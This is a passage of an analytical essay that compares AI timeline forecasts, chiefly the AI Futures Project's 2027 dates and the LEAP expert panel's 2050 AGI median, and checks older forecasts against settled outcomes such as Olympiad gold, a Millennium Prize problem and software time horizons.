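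If progress remains much faster on checkable tasks than on other work for several more years, Barnett's and Erdil's dates should both move later. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of checkable tasks that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years. If models could by then finish checkable projects that take a person a year, but still couldn't design a useful test or run a small project without supervision, Barnett could no longer say that models were mastering the remaining domains on schedule, and Erdil would have a reason to give more weight to the long tail of his forecast.

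Neither result would quite isolate transfer from coding, since a company could also teach a model to play unfamiliar games by paying for a lot of new training. Barnett's furniture test could isolate it if researchers gave two models, one much better at coding than the other, the same small number of robot demonstrations and compared how well each assembled a piece of furniture it had never encountered. Erdil would have reason to bring his date forward if the better coder did much better, and Barnett would have reason to push his back if both did equally badly.

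## The AI Futures Project's 2027 and the LEAP panel's 2050

Two of the best-known AGI forecasts of 2026 are about as far apart as Erdil's and Barnett's dates for faster economic growth. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel put AGI in 2050. Both forecasts leave out physical work, so the 22-year gap can't be explained by one group requiring capable robots.

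### From automated coder to top-expert AI

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach three milestones. The earliest is the automated coder, which an AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. With a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which covers all of AI research, a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and Lifland and colleagues also describe it as able to automate all white-collar work.

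A company with an automated coder could still have useful engineers. If AI did two-thirds of the programming and people did the rest, the company would give up the people before the AI, although losing either would hurt. This is close to what Cotra calls parity. SAR is a higher standard because the AI must beat the world's best researchers, and TED-AI extends that standard to every kind of desk work. An automated coder and TED-AI therefore differ in both threshold and domain.

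These are medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave during 2026:

| Milestone | When they gave the date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| SAR | Before the November update | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| SAR | November | 2027 | 2027 |

The April dates come from the AI Futures Project, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland's earlier date for SAR. For TED-AI, the November update's 35–65% is presumably the range of the authors' answers. An author who answered 65% has a median in 2027 or earlier, and one who answered 35% has a median in 2028 or later.

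Changing the milestone from an automated coder to SAR moves Kokotajlo's date by only about half a year and Lifland's hardly at all. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter by August, so the real difference between the milestones is probably a little larger. In April, the two men differed by about two years on the automated coder. New evidence caused the largest change in the table, moving Lifland's date for SAR by about three years and removing most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo.

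A forecaster who expects one milestone sooner than someone else does may expect the next one later. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, one reader expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later, and so expected a longer wait between automating coding and automating everything else. The reader had first described these forecasts differently and corrected them after more thought, adding, "My views aren't that stable on reflection." Gaps of a year or two between these forecasters may therefore not mean much.

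### Why the authors moved to 2027

The largest single reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This figure corresponds to AI's 80% share of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. In August, the probability of so large a speed-up by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one.

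The authors then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing ideas and experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff report that AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
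| Run the group's own model, keeping only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume no extra acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. The group's model includes that feedback, which is partly why its date is earlier. The date moves later again if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on much the same news about Anthropic. If the acceleration were 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that staff may overstate how much AI helps them, and that they themselves published quickly and may have made errors.

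None of these dates is quite what the authors believe. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* separates its models' output from its "all-things-considered" forecasts, which include the authors' adjustments. Their forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 is a judgment they made after looking at the models, so it's fair to compare it with the judgments of LEAP's experts.

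Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting. He suspects that many of them are correcting an earlier failure to take the AI companies' own statements seriously. If he is right, some of Lifland's three-year move reflects evidence that was already public.

Naam objects that AI does much worse on real research work than the group's forecasts imply. Much of his argument is about METR's time horizons, which the original AI Futures model used to estimate how much computing power an automated coder would need. The November extrapolations in the table use other measures, so this criticism applies to them less directly. But they also depend on AI continuing to improve at the messy parts of research, which Naam doubts will happen fast enough.

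### What LEAP asked its experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, which began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys superforecasters and the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so LEAP collects many considered answers. The AI Futures Project instead has a few people who work on the question for months.

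The panel answered the AGI question in its eighth survey, Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The system must meet this standard in every mainly non-physical occupation, in all sectors, measured against how people performed in 2025.

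The word "every" makes this standard demanding. An AI that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would not meet it if good psychotherapists still did better on more than a tenth of their tasks. Fixing human performance at its 2025 level makes the standard a little easier to meet, because the standard doesn't rise when professionals improve by using AI.

The panel predicted when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, so AGI itself could arrive earlier. Researchers might need years to test an AI in every occupation, and some panellists might take even longer to agree.

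In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute instead describes the date as the first year in which a commercial AI beats the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to top human performance, and drops the cost limit, the need to succeed in every occupation and the need for panellists to agree. An expert could easily give different dates for the two versions.

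Multiplying the experts' conditional answers by their 80% chance of recognition before 2100 gives a rough overall forecast:

| Year | Experts' chance, if the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The last column combines medians from separate answers, so it may not match what any one expert believes. The other 20% covers several possibilities. Some experts may think AGI is too hard to build this century, while others may expect that a war will stop the research or that the panellists will never agree. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median of 2047.

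### Matching the milestones

The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for SAR, which only has to do AI research, while LEAP's 2050 date is for AGI that has to do all office work. TED-AI is a much closer match to LEAP's AGI. The AI Futures Project's date for TED-AI is about 2028, so using it instead narrows the 23-year gap by only about a year.

LEAP has no date for SAR, so we can't switch its forecast from AGI to SAR. Doing so might change the date much more than the switch we made to the AI Futures forecast. LEAP's median expert expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2030, 20 years before AGI, and might also date SAR well before 2050. How much domain matters therefore depends on which forecast we adjust, because the AI Futures Project expects AI to master AI research and other office work at about the same time, and LEAP's experts may not.

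TED-AI and LEAP's AGI cover almost the same work, but TED-AI has to beat top experts, whereas LEAP's AGI only has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile. Based on that threshold alone, LEAP's milestone is easier and should come first. But its cost limit and the requirement that customers can buy the system make it harder to reach, and the company that builds the best system might keep it in-house for months. Waiting for panellists to agree adds more time.

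The forecasts were also made at different times of year. In spring 2026, when LEAP's experts answered, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected an automated coder in mid-2028 and mid-2030, respectively. They would have expected TED-AI later, perhaps between 2029 and 2032. Comparing LEAP's answers with those dates removes any effect of news between May and November.

Here is a rough estimate of how much each difference contributes. The adjustments for the threshold and for recognition are guesses, since neither group has forecast when the other's milestone will be reached.

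| Adjustment | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Starting gap, TED-AI in about 2028 and AGI in 2050 | 22 years |
| Domain | About 0 |
| Use the AI Futures Project's likely dates from spring 2026 | 1–4 years narrower |
| Allow for price, commercial release and recognition by the panel | 1–5 years narrower |
| Lower TED-AI's standard to the 90th percentile | 0–1 year wider |
| Remaining gap | 13–21 years |

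On these guesses, roughly 60% to 95% of the gap is disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The largest uncertainty is how long the panel would take to recognise AGI. The whole gap could be explained without disagreement about speed only if more than half of the panellists still denied that AGI existed about two decades after AI could outdo top experts at virtually everything. That is hard to believe if anyone can buy the system and try it.

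The overall probabilities support the same conclusion. The most cautious AI Futures forecaster gives a 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The typical LEAP expert gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, more than a decade later. Even if the panel took ten years to recognise AGI, that expert would still be much less confident than the AI Futures forecaster.

The table leaves out two conditions that have opposite effects. LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100. Without that condition, the median is about 2057, and the remaining gap widens to 20–28 years. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its dates for SAR, and probably in those for TED-AI, whereas LEAP's experts were free to allow for one. If they expect governments or companies to slow AI down, some of the gap reflects their view of politics rather than of the technology.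 We don't know how much, but they would have to expect a slowdown of more than a decade for it to explain most of the gap.

### Whether AI researchers would quickly automate everything else

The remaining disagreement is probably mainly about what happens after AI can do AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow SAR quickly, because a company could use a SAR to build better AI.

The panel already knew this feedback argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the institute designed the panel's fourth survey partly to get forecasts about it. So unfamiliarity with the argument doesn't by itself explain the later dates in Wave 8. The experts may think the feedback will be weak, or that other obstacles, such as a lack of training data for particular jobs, will matter more.

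The two groups could therefore agree on the definition of SAR, and even on its date, but still give dates many years apart for AI that can do every office job. They would disagree about transfer, or about whether faster research can make up for a lack of it.

### Signs that the wording matters to LEAP's experts

The panel's other answers suggest that 2050 may be a poor summary of when its experts expect dramatic change. In Wave 8, the experts forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts on average gave a 24% chance to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10.

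That is a 35% chance of an impact at least as great as agriculture's by 2040. The same panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and drawing a straight line between the dates in the table puts the 35% mark at about 2047. This may be because many experts think AI could transform society without beating good professionals in every office job. If so, LEAP's strict definition of AGI makes the panel look more doubtful about AI than it is. The comparison isn't exact, because the AGI figures are medians while the impact figures are averages, which a few very confident experts can pull up.

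In the panel's first surveys, in 2025, experts considered three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that experts gave an average chance of 23% to the "rapid" scenario, which came closest to what leaders of AI companies were predicting, and 28% to the "slow" one, in which AI improves little. If rapid progress by 2030 means something close to AGI, 23% is also hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI nine years later, especially since the panel's expectations for AI rose slightly between 2025 and 2026.

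Part of the answer is that the experts had to say which scenario would match best, and a world could resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two without including everything in it. Another problem is that the experts were asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but Murphy and colleagues treat the answers as probabilities. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of panellists to call it rapid, would also answer 23% for the rapid scenario.

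In these results, the definition matters more within LEAP than it does in the comparison with TED-AI, but they aren't evidence that domain matters. The impact scale measures AI's effect on society, so it differs from the AGI question in deployment. The scenarios differ from the AGI question in how closely the world must match the description.

### Half uncertainty, half disagreement

Murphy and colleagues also estimated how much LEAP's experts disagree. In the first three surveys, across all questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation and each forecaster's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Neither figure measures how much of the spread in AI forecasts comes from differing definitions.

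The calculation resembles the one for domain's share, but it groups the answers by forecaster. Let Y be the outcome of one question, such as the percentage of American work hours that AI will assist with in 2030, and let F be the forecaster. Pick an expert at random, then pick an outcome according to that expert's probabilities. The variance of the result is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|F)] + Var(E[Y|F])

E[Var(Y|F)] is the average expert's own uncertainty, and Var(E[Y|F]) measures how far apart the experts' central forecasts are.

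Suppose one expert thinks the figure will be either 10% or 20%, with equal odds, and another thinks it will be either 20% or 30%, also with equal odds. Their central forecasts are 15% and 25%. Each expert's own variance is 25, and the variance between their central forecasts is also 25, so uncertainty and disagreement each make up half of the total variance of 50. Both experts are forecasting the same thing, so differences in definition contribute nothing to either half.

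LEAP's 51% therefore reflects disagreement within each domain, apart from any differences in how people read the question. It doesn't show how much of the spread in AGI dates comes from forecasters considering different domains, because measuring that requires comparing answers to different questions. If experts dated software to around 2030 and plumbing to around 2060, and differed by only a few years on each, domain would explain nearly all the variation in a mixed list of their dates, while disagreement could still account for 51% of the variation within each question.

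Some of the disagreements in LEAP are very large. Experts forecast what share of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of them expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%. They were all forecasting the same figure for the same year, but they had to judge how quickly the drug industry would adopt AI as well as what AI could do.

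The experts' professions explain little of this disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. Sarma and colleagues suggest that economists may give later AGI dates in public because they are thinking about the economy. If so, we would expect the professions to differ little once everyone answers the same question. However, individual experts' forecasts still differ widely even when they answer the same question.

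We can use the 51% to guess how far apart the panellists are on AGI. If we treat the typical expert's forecast as a bell curve, its quartiles of 2039 and 2065 correspond to a standard deviation of about 19 years. If the disagreement between experts is about as large as each expert's uncertainty on this question too, their central dates also have a standard deviation of about 19 years. Two experts picked at random would then differ by 22 years on average, the same as the gap between TED-AI and the panel's median.

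This is a rough guess, since the 51% comes from other questions in 2025 and AGI forecasts have a longer tail on the late side than a bell curve. If it is roughly right, about one LEAP expert in eight would have a central date around 2028 or earlier, so such a date would be early but not extraordinary.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree much less with each other. Suppose half of them gave TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028 and the other half gave it 65%, the widest split their range allows. Disagreement would account for only 9% of the total variance, and their own uncertainty for the other 91%. They work together, share a model and responded to the same METR report, so their agreement on 2027 is much weaker evidence than agreement among forecasters who had worked separately.

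## Forecasts about mathematics and software that can now be checked

Nobody can check yet whether LEAP's forecast of 2050 or the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 is more accurate. But forecasters have also answered much narrower questions, and events have settled or nearly settled a few of them.

If AGI forecasts differ because forecasters have different capabilities in mind, forecasts of when AI will win a mathematics medal should be close together, since that question specifies the capability. Once the outcome is known, we can also see who expected progress at about the right speed.

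### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts forecast the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One of them, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, scored 35 out of 42 points, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

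The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to this result, and to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

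Both groups thought an AI was very unlikely to win gold in the school mathematics contest by 2025, but the experts put the odds at about 1 to 11 and the superforecasters at about 1 to 42, a fourfold difference. The experts gave the actual result a higher probability than the superforecasters did on all three benchmarks. Forecasters are unlikely to differ much over what an AI must do to win gold in the contest, so the two groups seem to have disagreed about how soon AI would do it.

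### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The experts' median answers were 10%, 20% and 60%. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

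Individual experts were far apart. A quarter of them gave at least 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. To turn these percentages into dates, suppose that an expert thinks the chance of a solution is the same every year. A probability p over T years then becomes an even chance after

m = T × ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p))

From the survey to the end of 2040 is about 15.3 years, which gives these dates:

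| Position among the experts | Chance by 2040 | Year of an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 10% | 2126 |
| 25th percentile | 30% | 2055 |
| Median | 60% | 2037 |
| 75th percentile | 81% | 2032 |
| 90th percentile | 95% | 2029 |

The dates are rough because they assume the same chance every year, which hardly anyone believes. But although the question is only about mathematics, the middle half of the experts' dates span about 23 years, slightly more than the gap between AGI forecasts of 2028 and 2050.

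Some of this spread comes from the question's wording. Experts who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while those who gave low ones wanted a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without it. Some of the low forecasters also noted that the institute waits at least two years after publication to award a prize, which they thought made recognition by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do. These differences would have been smaller if LEAP had specified how much AI had to contribute and what counted as recognition.

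Forecasters also disagreed about the facts. Many low forecasters started from the record of one Millennium Prize Problem solved in 25 years. High forecasters mostly ignored that record or thought AI would make it a poor guide. Low forecasters often argued that existing kinds of model could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts these problems need. High forecasters thought steady improvements, human collaborators and proof-checking tools would be enough. They also trusted Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems. One sceptic instead trusted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them.

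In November 2026, 14 months after the survey, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to 76,000. If LEAP waits for the prize, the proof can't count before late 2028. An expert who gave almost no chance for 2027 because of that delay could still be right about the question, though any expert who thought AI was incapable of such mathematics was wrong.

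AI researchers had expected this to take much longer. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of AI solving a problem of this kind by 2050. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median answer was about 2054.

### Eight-hour software tasks

In spring 2026, LEAP asked superforecasters, experts and the public when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The three groups also forecast the longest task, in human time, that AI would manage at 80% success by the end of 2026, and their answers to this second question were nearly the same.

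| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Year for eight hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | Nearly 3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | Over 7 years |

The last column is calculated from the other two, counting from the end of 2026 to the middle of the forecast year. Experts expected the increase from 3.4 hours to 8, about 1.2 doublings, to take three and a half years. But AI could manage only an hour and a half when the survey opened in April, so they also expected more than one doubling in the remaining eight months of 2026. Either they expected progress to slow abruptly in 2027, or they answered the two questions separately without checking that the answers were consistent.

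The forecasters nearly agreed about 2026, as the domain explanation predicts, but that may be only because they all started from the figure of an hour and a half and added a bit. When they had to judge how fast AI would improve over several years, the medians were up to nine years apart.

Carelessness is probably not the main reason for the public's answers, though some people may have misunderstood a technical question or answered carelessly. Using LEAP's earlier surveys, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had been accurate in other studies with those who hadn't. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

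All three groups' forecasts now look too slow. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was within the range of forecasts for the end of the year.

The best models have improved since, and there are two rough estimates of their horizon at 80% success by November 2026. METR's newer tests gave horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, as it was on METR's original tasks, it would be about five and a half hours. The ratio Naam found between real tasks at OpenAI and estimates from benchmarks implies nearly nine hours. So AI may have passed eight hours already. If the lower estimate is right and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

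These measurements are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months, which is small compared with the years separating the groups.

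The meaning of "software tasks" would matter more. Someone who took it to mean ordinary work at a company could reasonably have given a later date than someone who expected the same progress but had METR's self-contained tests in mind. On real research tasks inside OpenAI that take a person four to eight hours, agents succeeded 35% of the time in October.

### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

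Some of the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports a score of 94% by September 2026. In programming, Todd had expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest problems. His forecast was well above the average for every LEAP group, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

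Forecasters with early AGI dates don't always expect fast progress on everything. In March 2025 Todd argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, below the median expert's 10%. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. He misjudged how far progress on one kind of mathematics would carry over to another, a question similar to the one forecasters disagree about for whole domains.

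Todd scores different groups by different rules. LEAP's panellists gave numbers for fixed dates, while company leaders mostly made remarks in interviews, which he grades by a rule of thumb. He writes that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This rule is generous, because stretching Dario Amodei's "two to three years" from January 2025 by the same factor would give a range of 2027 to 2034, which covers most of the executives' AGI dates.

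AI Forecast Ledger, which grades forecasts as hits or misses, rates the company leaders much lower than Todd does. By August 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions, and only the one about Olympiad gold was a hit. Three of the four misses were predictions for the end of 2025: Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that it would join the workforce as agents. The Ledger picks the most publicized claims, while Todd relies mainly on benchmarks. Both lists are so short that the leaders' apparent accuracy depends largely on which questions were chosen.

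### Are slow forecasters also late forecasters?

If the same groups are slow on narrow questions and late on AGI, their AGI dates probably differ because of how fast they expect progress to be. Two surveys allow a comparison:

| Survey | Group | Narrow question | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | 1% by 2030 |
| XPT, 2022 | Experts | 8.6% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | 9% by 2030 |
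| LEAP, 2026 | Superforecasters | 2028 for eight-hour tasks | 2047 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | 2030 for eight-hour tasks | 2050 |

The XPT's AGI figures are forecasters' estimates of the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In both surveys, the group that forecast later progress on the narrow question also expected AGI later. That group was the superforecasters in 2022 and the experts in 2026, so the pattern doesn't depend on superforecasters always being more cautious.

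However, two pairs of groups would show this pattern by chance a quarter of the time. The XPT groups also disagreed more about AGI than about the Olympiad, with the experts' odds about ten times the superforecasters' for AGI by 2030 and four times for Olympiad gold. A general difference in how fast they expected AI to progress may explain part of the gap on AGI, while the rest concerns what AI would still lack after mastering contest mathematics.

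Comparing individual forecasters gives better evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the best benchmark scores AI would reach by the end of 2025 and said when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Those who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Different ideas of what work advanced AI would do cannot easily explain this on their own, because a set of mathematics problems is the same for everyone.

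But the people with early HLMI dates were no more accurate. Their average score for accuracy was −0.014, against +0.059 for those with later dates (higher is better), and a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The median forecasts, which both sets of people contributed to, were fairly good:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
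| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |

Nearly three-quarters of these respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so "late" here often means the 2030s. The survey can't show how accurate people who expect HLMI in 2060 or 2100 would have been. But the respondents' accuracy on mathematics shows that people who followed AI closely could foresee its progress in 2025.

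Forecasters who give late AGI dates don't always give low benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI points to Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how much benchmark gains indicate progress towards HLMI. They could give identical forecasts for FrontierMath and still be decades apart on AGI. Their agreement on a mathematics question wouldn't show that they agree about office work, and Erdil's late date would come from his doubts that benchmark gains transfer to other work.

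LEAP panellists dated eight-hour software tasks and AGI in the same survey, so the Forecasting Research Institute could run a more direct test by checking whether panellists who gave later software dates also gave later AGI dates. The published medians can't show this, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person.

### How much one surprise proves

The experts gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the medals favour the experts by a ratio of about 3.7 to 1. This is modest evidence. It doesn't refute the superforecasters' estimate, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, and someone with strong reasons to trust the superforecasters could still trust them afterwards.

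The four XPT results together are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on whether they count as separate surprises. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply:

3.7 × 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 ≈ 65

If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected after 2022. If they count as only one result, the ratio is about 3 to 1, the typical figure for a single question. The right ratio is between the two, probably nearer 3 to 1, because a forecaster who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all four questions.

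None of this affects the test of the domain explanation, which depends on how far apart the forecasts were before anyone knew the outcomes. LEAP's experts would have disagreed just as much about the Millennium problems if Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Which questions come due first

The survey teams wrote their questions before the outcomes were known, but anyone who now chooses which questions to discuss can see which groups forecast badly. The Olympiad and Millennium questions get attention partly because the results were so surprising.

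Questions with distant deadlines also introduce a bias. The Millennium question runs to 2040 and could be settled in 2026 only because AI succeeded. If AI had kept failing, the pessimists would not have been proved right until 2040. Any list of long-range forecasts settled so far will therefore contain too many cases in which AI beat expectations. The benchmark questions that Epoch AI analysed avoid this problem because they all closed at the end of 2025, whatever happened. The median forecast was clearly too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and about right on the other two, which supports a much milder verdict than Todd's.

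The XPT allows a similar check, because the Forecasting Research Institute scored all 38 XPT questions that had come due. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts in each field had expected faster progress than the superforecasters, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

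The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. That comparison concerned risk rather than AGI dates, but it is a reason for caution about using a few years of benchmark forecasts to decide whose AGI date to believe.

### Fast domains and slow ones

AI has improved fastest in mathematics and software, where answers are easy to check, so a forecaster who was far too pessimistic about the Olympiad might be about right on nursing. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's graph covers software tasks and is weak evidence about general intelligence. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate every job.

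Tests of ordinary work support the experts' caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from Epoch AI to six models, including two of the strongest public ones. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. LEAP defines AGI as beating good professionals in every desk job, so the median expert's AGI forecast of 2050 could still prove more accurate than that expert's forecasts about mathematics.

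This is a good reason not to move every AGI date forward by the number of years that forecasters were wrong about the Riemann hypothesis. It is weaker support for the idea that forecasts differ because forecasters are predicting different capabilities. Mathematics and software have clear questions, public scores and long records of past progress, which should make agreement easier. If experts can still differ by more than two decades on a problem in mathematics, there is little reason to expect them to agree more closely on when a robot will be able to do a plumber's job.

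## Forecasts of what happens once the capability exists

Two people who both expect AGI in 2030 can disagree about almost everything that comes after it, and Ajeya Cotra thinks this is now common. A decade ago, people argued about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Today even many people who worry little about AI expect AGI within ten years. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that the disagreement about timing has shifted to how long AI will take to transform the world after AGI arrives.

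Cotra compares people's views by asking how fast physical technology would improve if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The answer is the number of years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, that those fields would make in each calendar year.

Cotra describes three views of what happens once the capability exists. On the fast view, AI takes months to improve its own software until it is vastly superhuman. Physical technology changes little in that time, but then makes centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI must also automate the factories and power plants it depends on, so the same transformation takes years. On the third view, automating science speeds up scientific progress only modestly or just keeps it from slowing down. Cotra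 suspects that most people who doubt that AI could wipe out humanity hold this third view.

Made-up numbers can illustrate how far apart these views are. If technology improved 10% faster after 2028 than before, the world would reach the level otherwise expected in 2100 in about 2093. At ten times the old pace, it would get there in 2035, and at 100 times, in about nine months. Three forecasters could each hold one of these views and all give 2028 as their date for AGI.

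Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel at a DealBook event in New York where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists thought AGI was more likely than not by 2030. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade, so at least five must have given both answers. When Cotra asked about the apparent contradiction, some of them quickly began asking what AGI really means. They had answered with a milder definition in mind than the one they had agreed to.

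Some of the disagreement is about AI's effects rather than about words. In the same interview, Rob Wiblin noted that thoughtful people's forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth run from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to a peak of 1,000% a year or more. Cotra thinks the two sides start from different stretches of history. The slower side points out that rich economies have grown by about 2% a year for over a century, and that electricity, television and computers never produced a visible jump. The faster side looks back 10,000 years and sees growth accelerating from perhaps 0.1% a year. The slower side explains the other's mistake by saying that people always expect a revolution, while the faster side says that people always assume bottlenecks without checking how much they would matter.

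### A self-sufficient AI population

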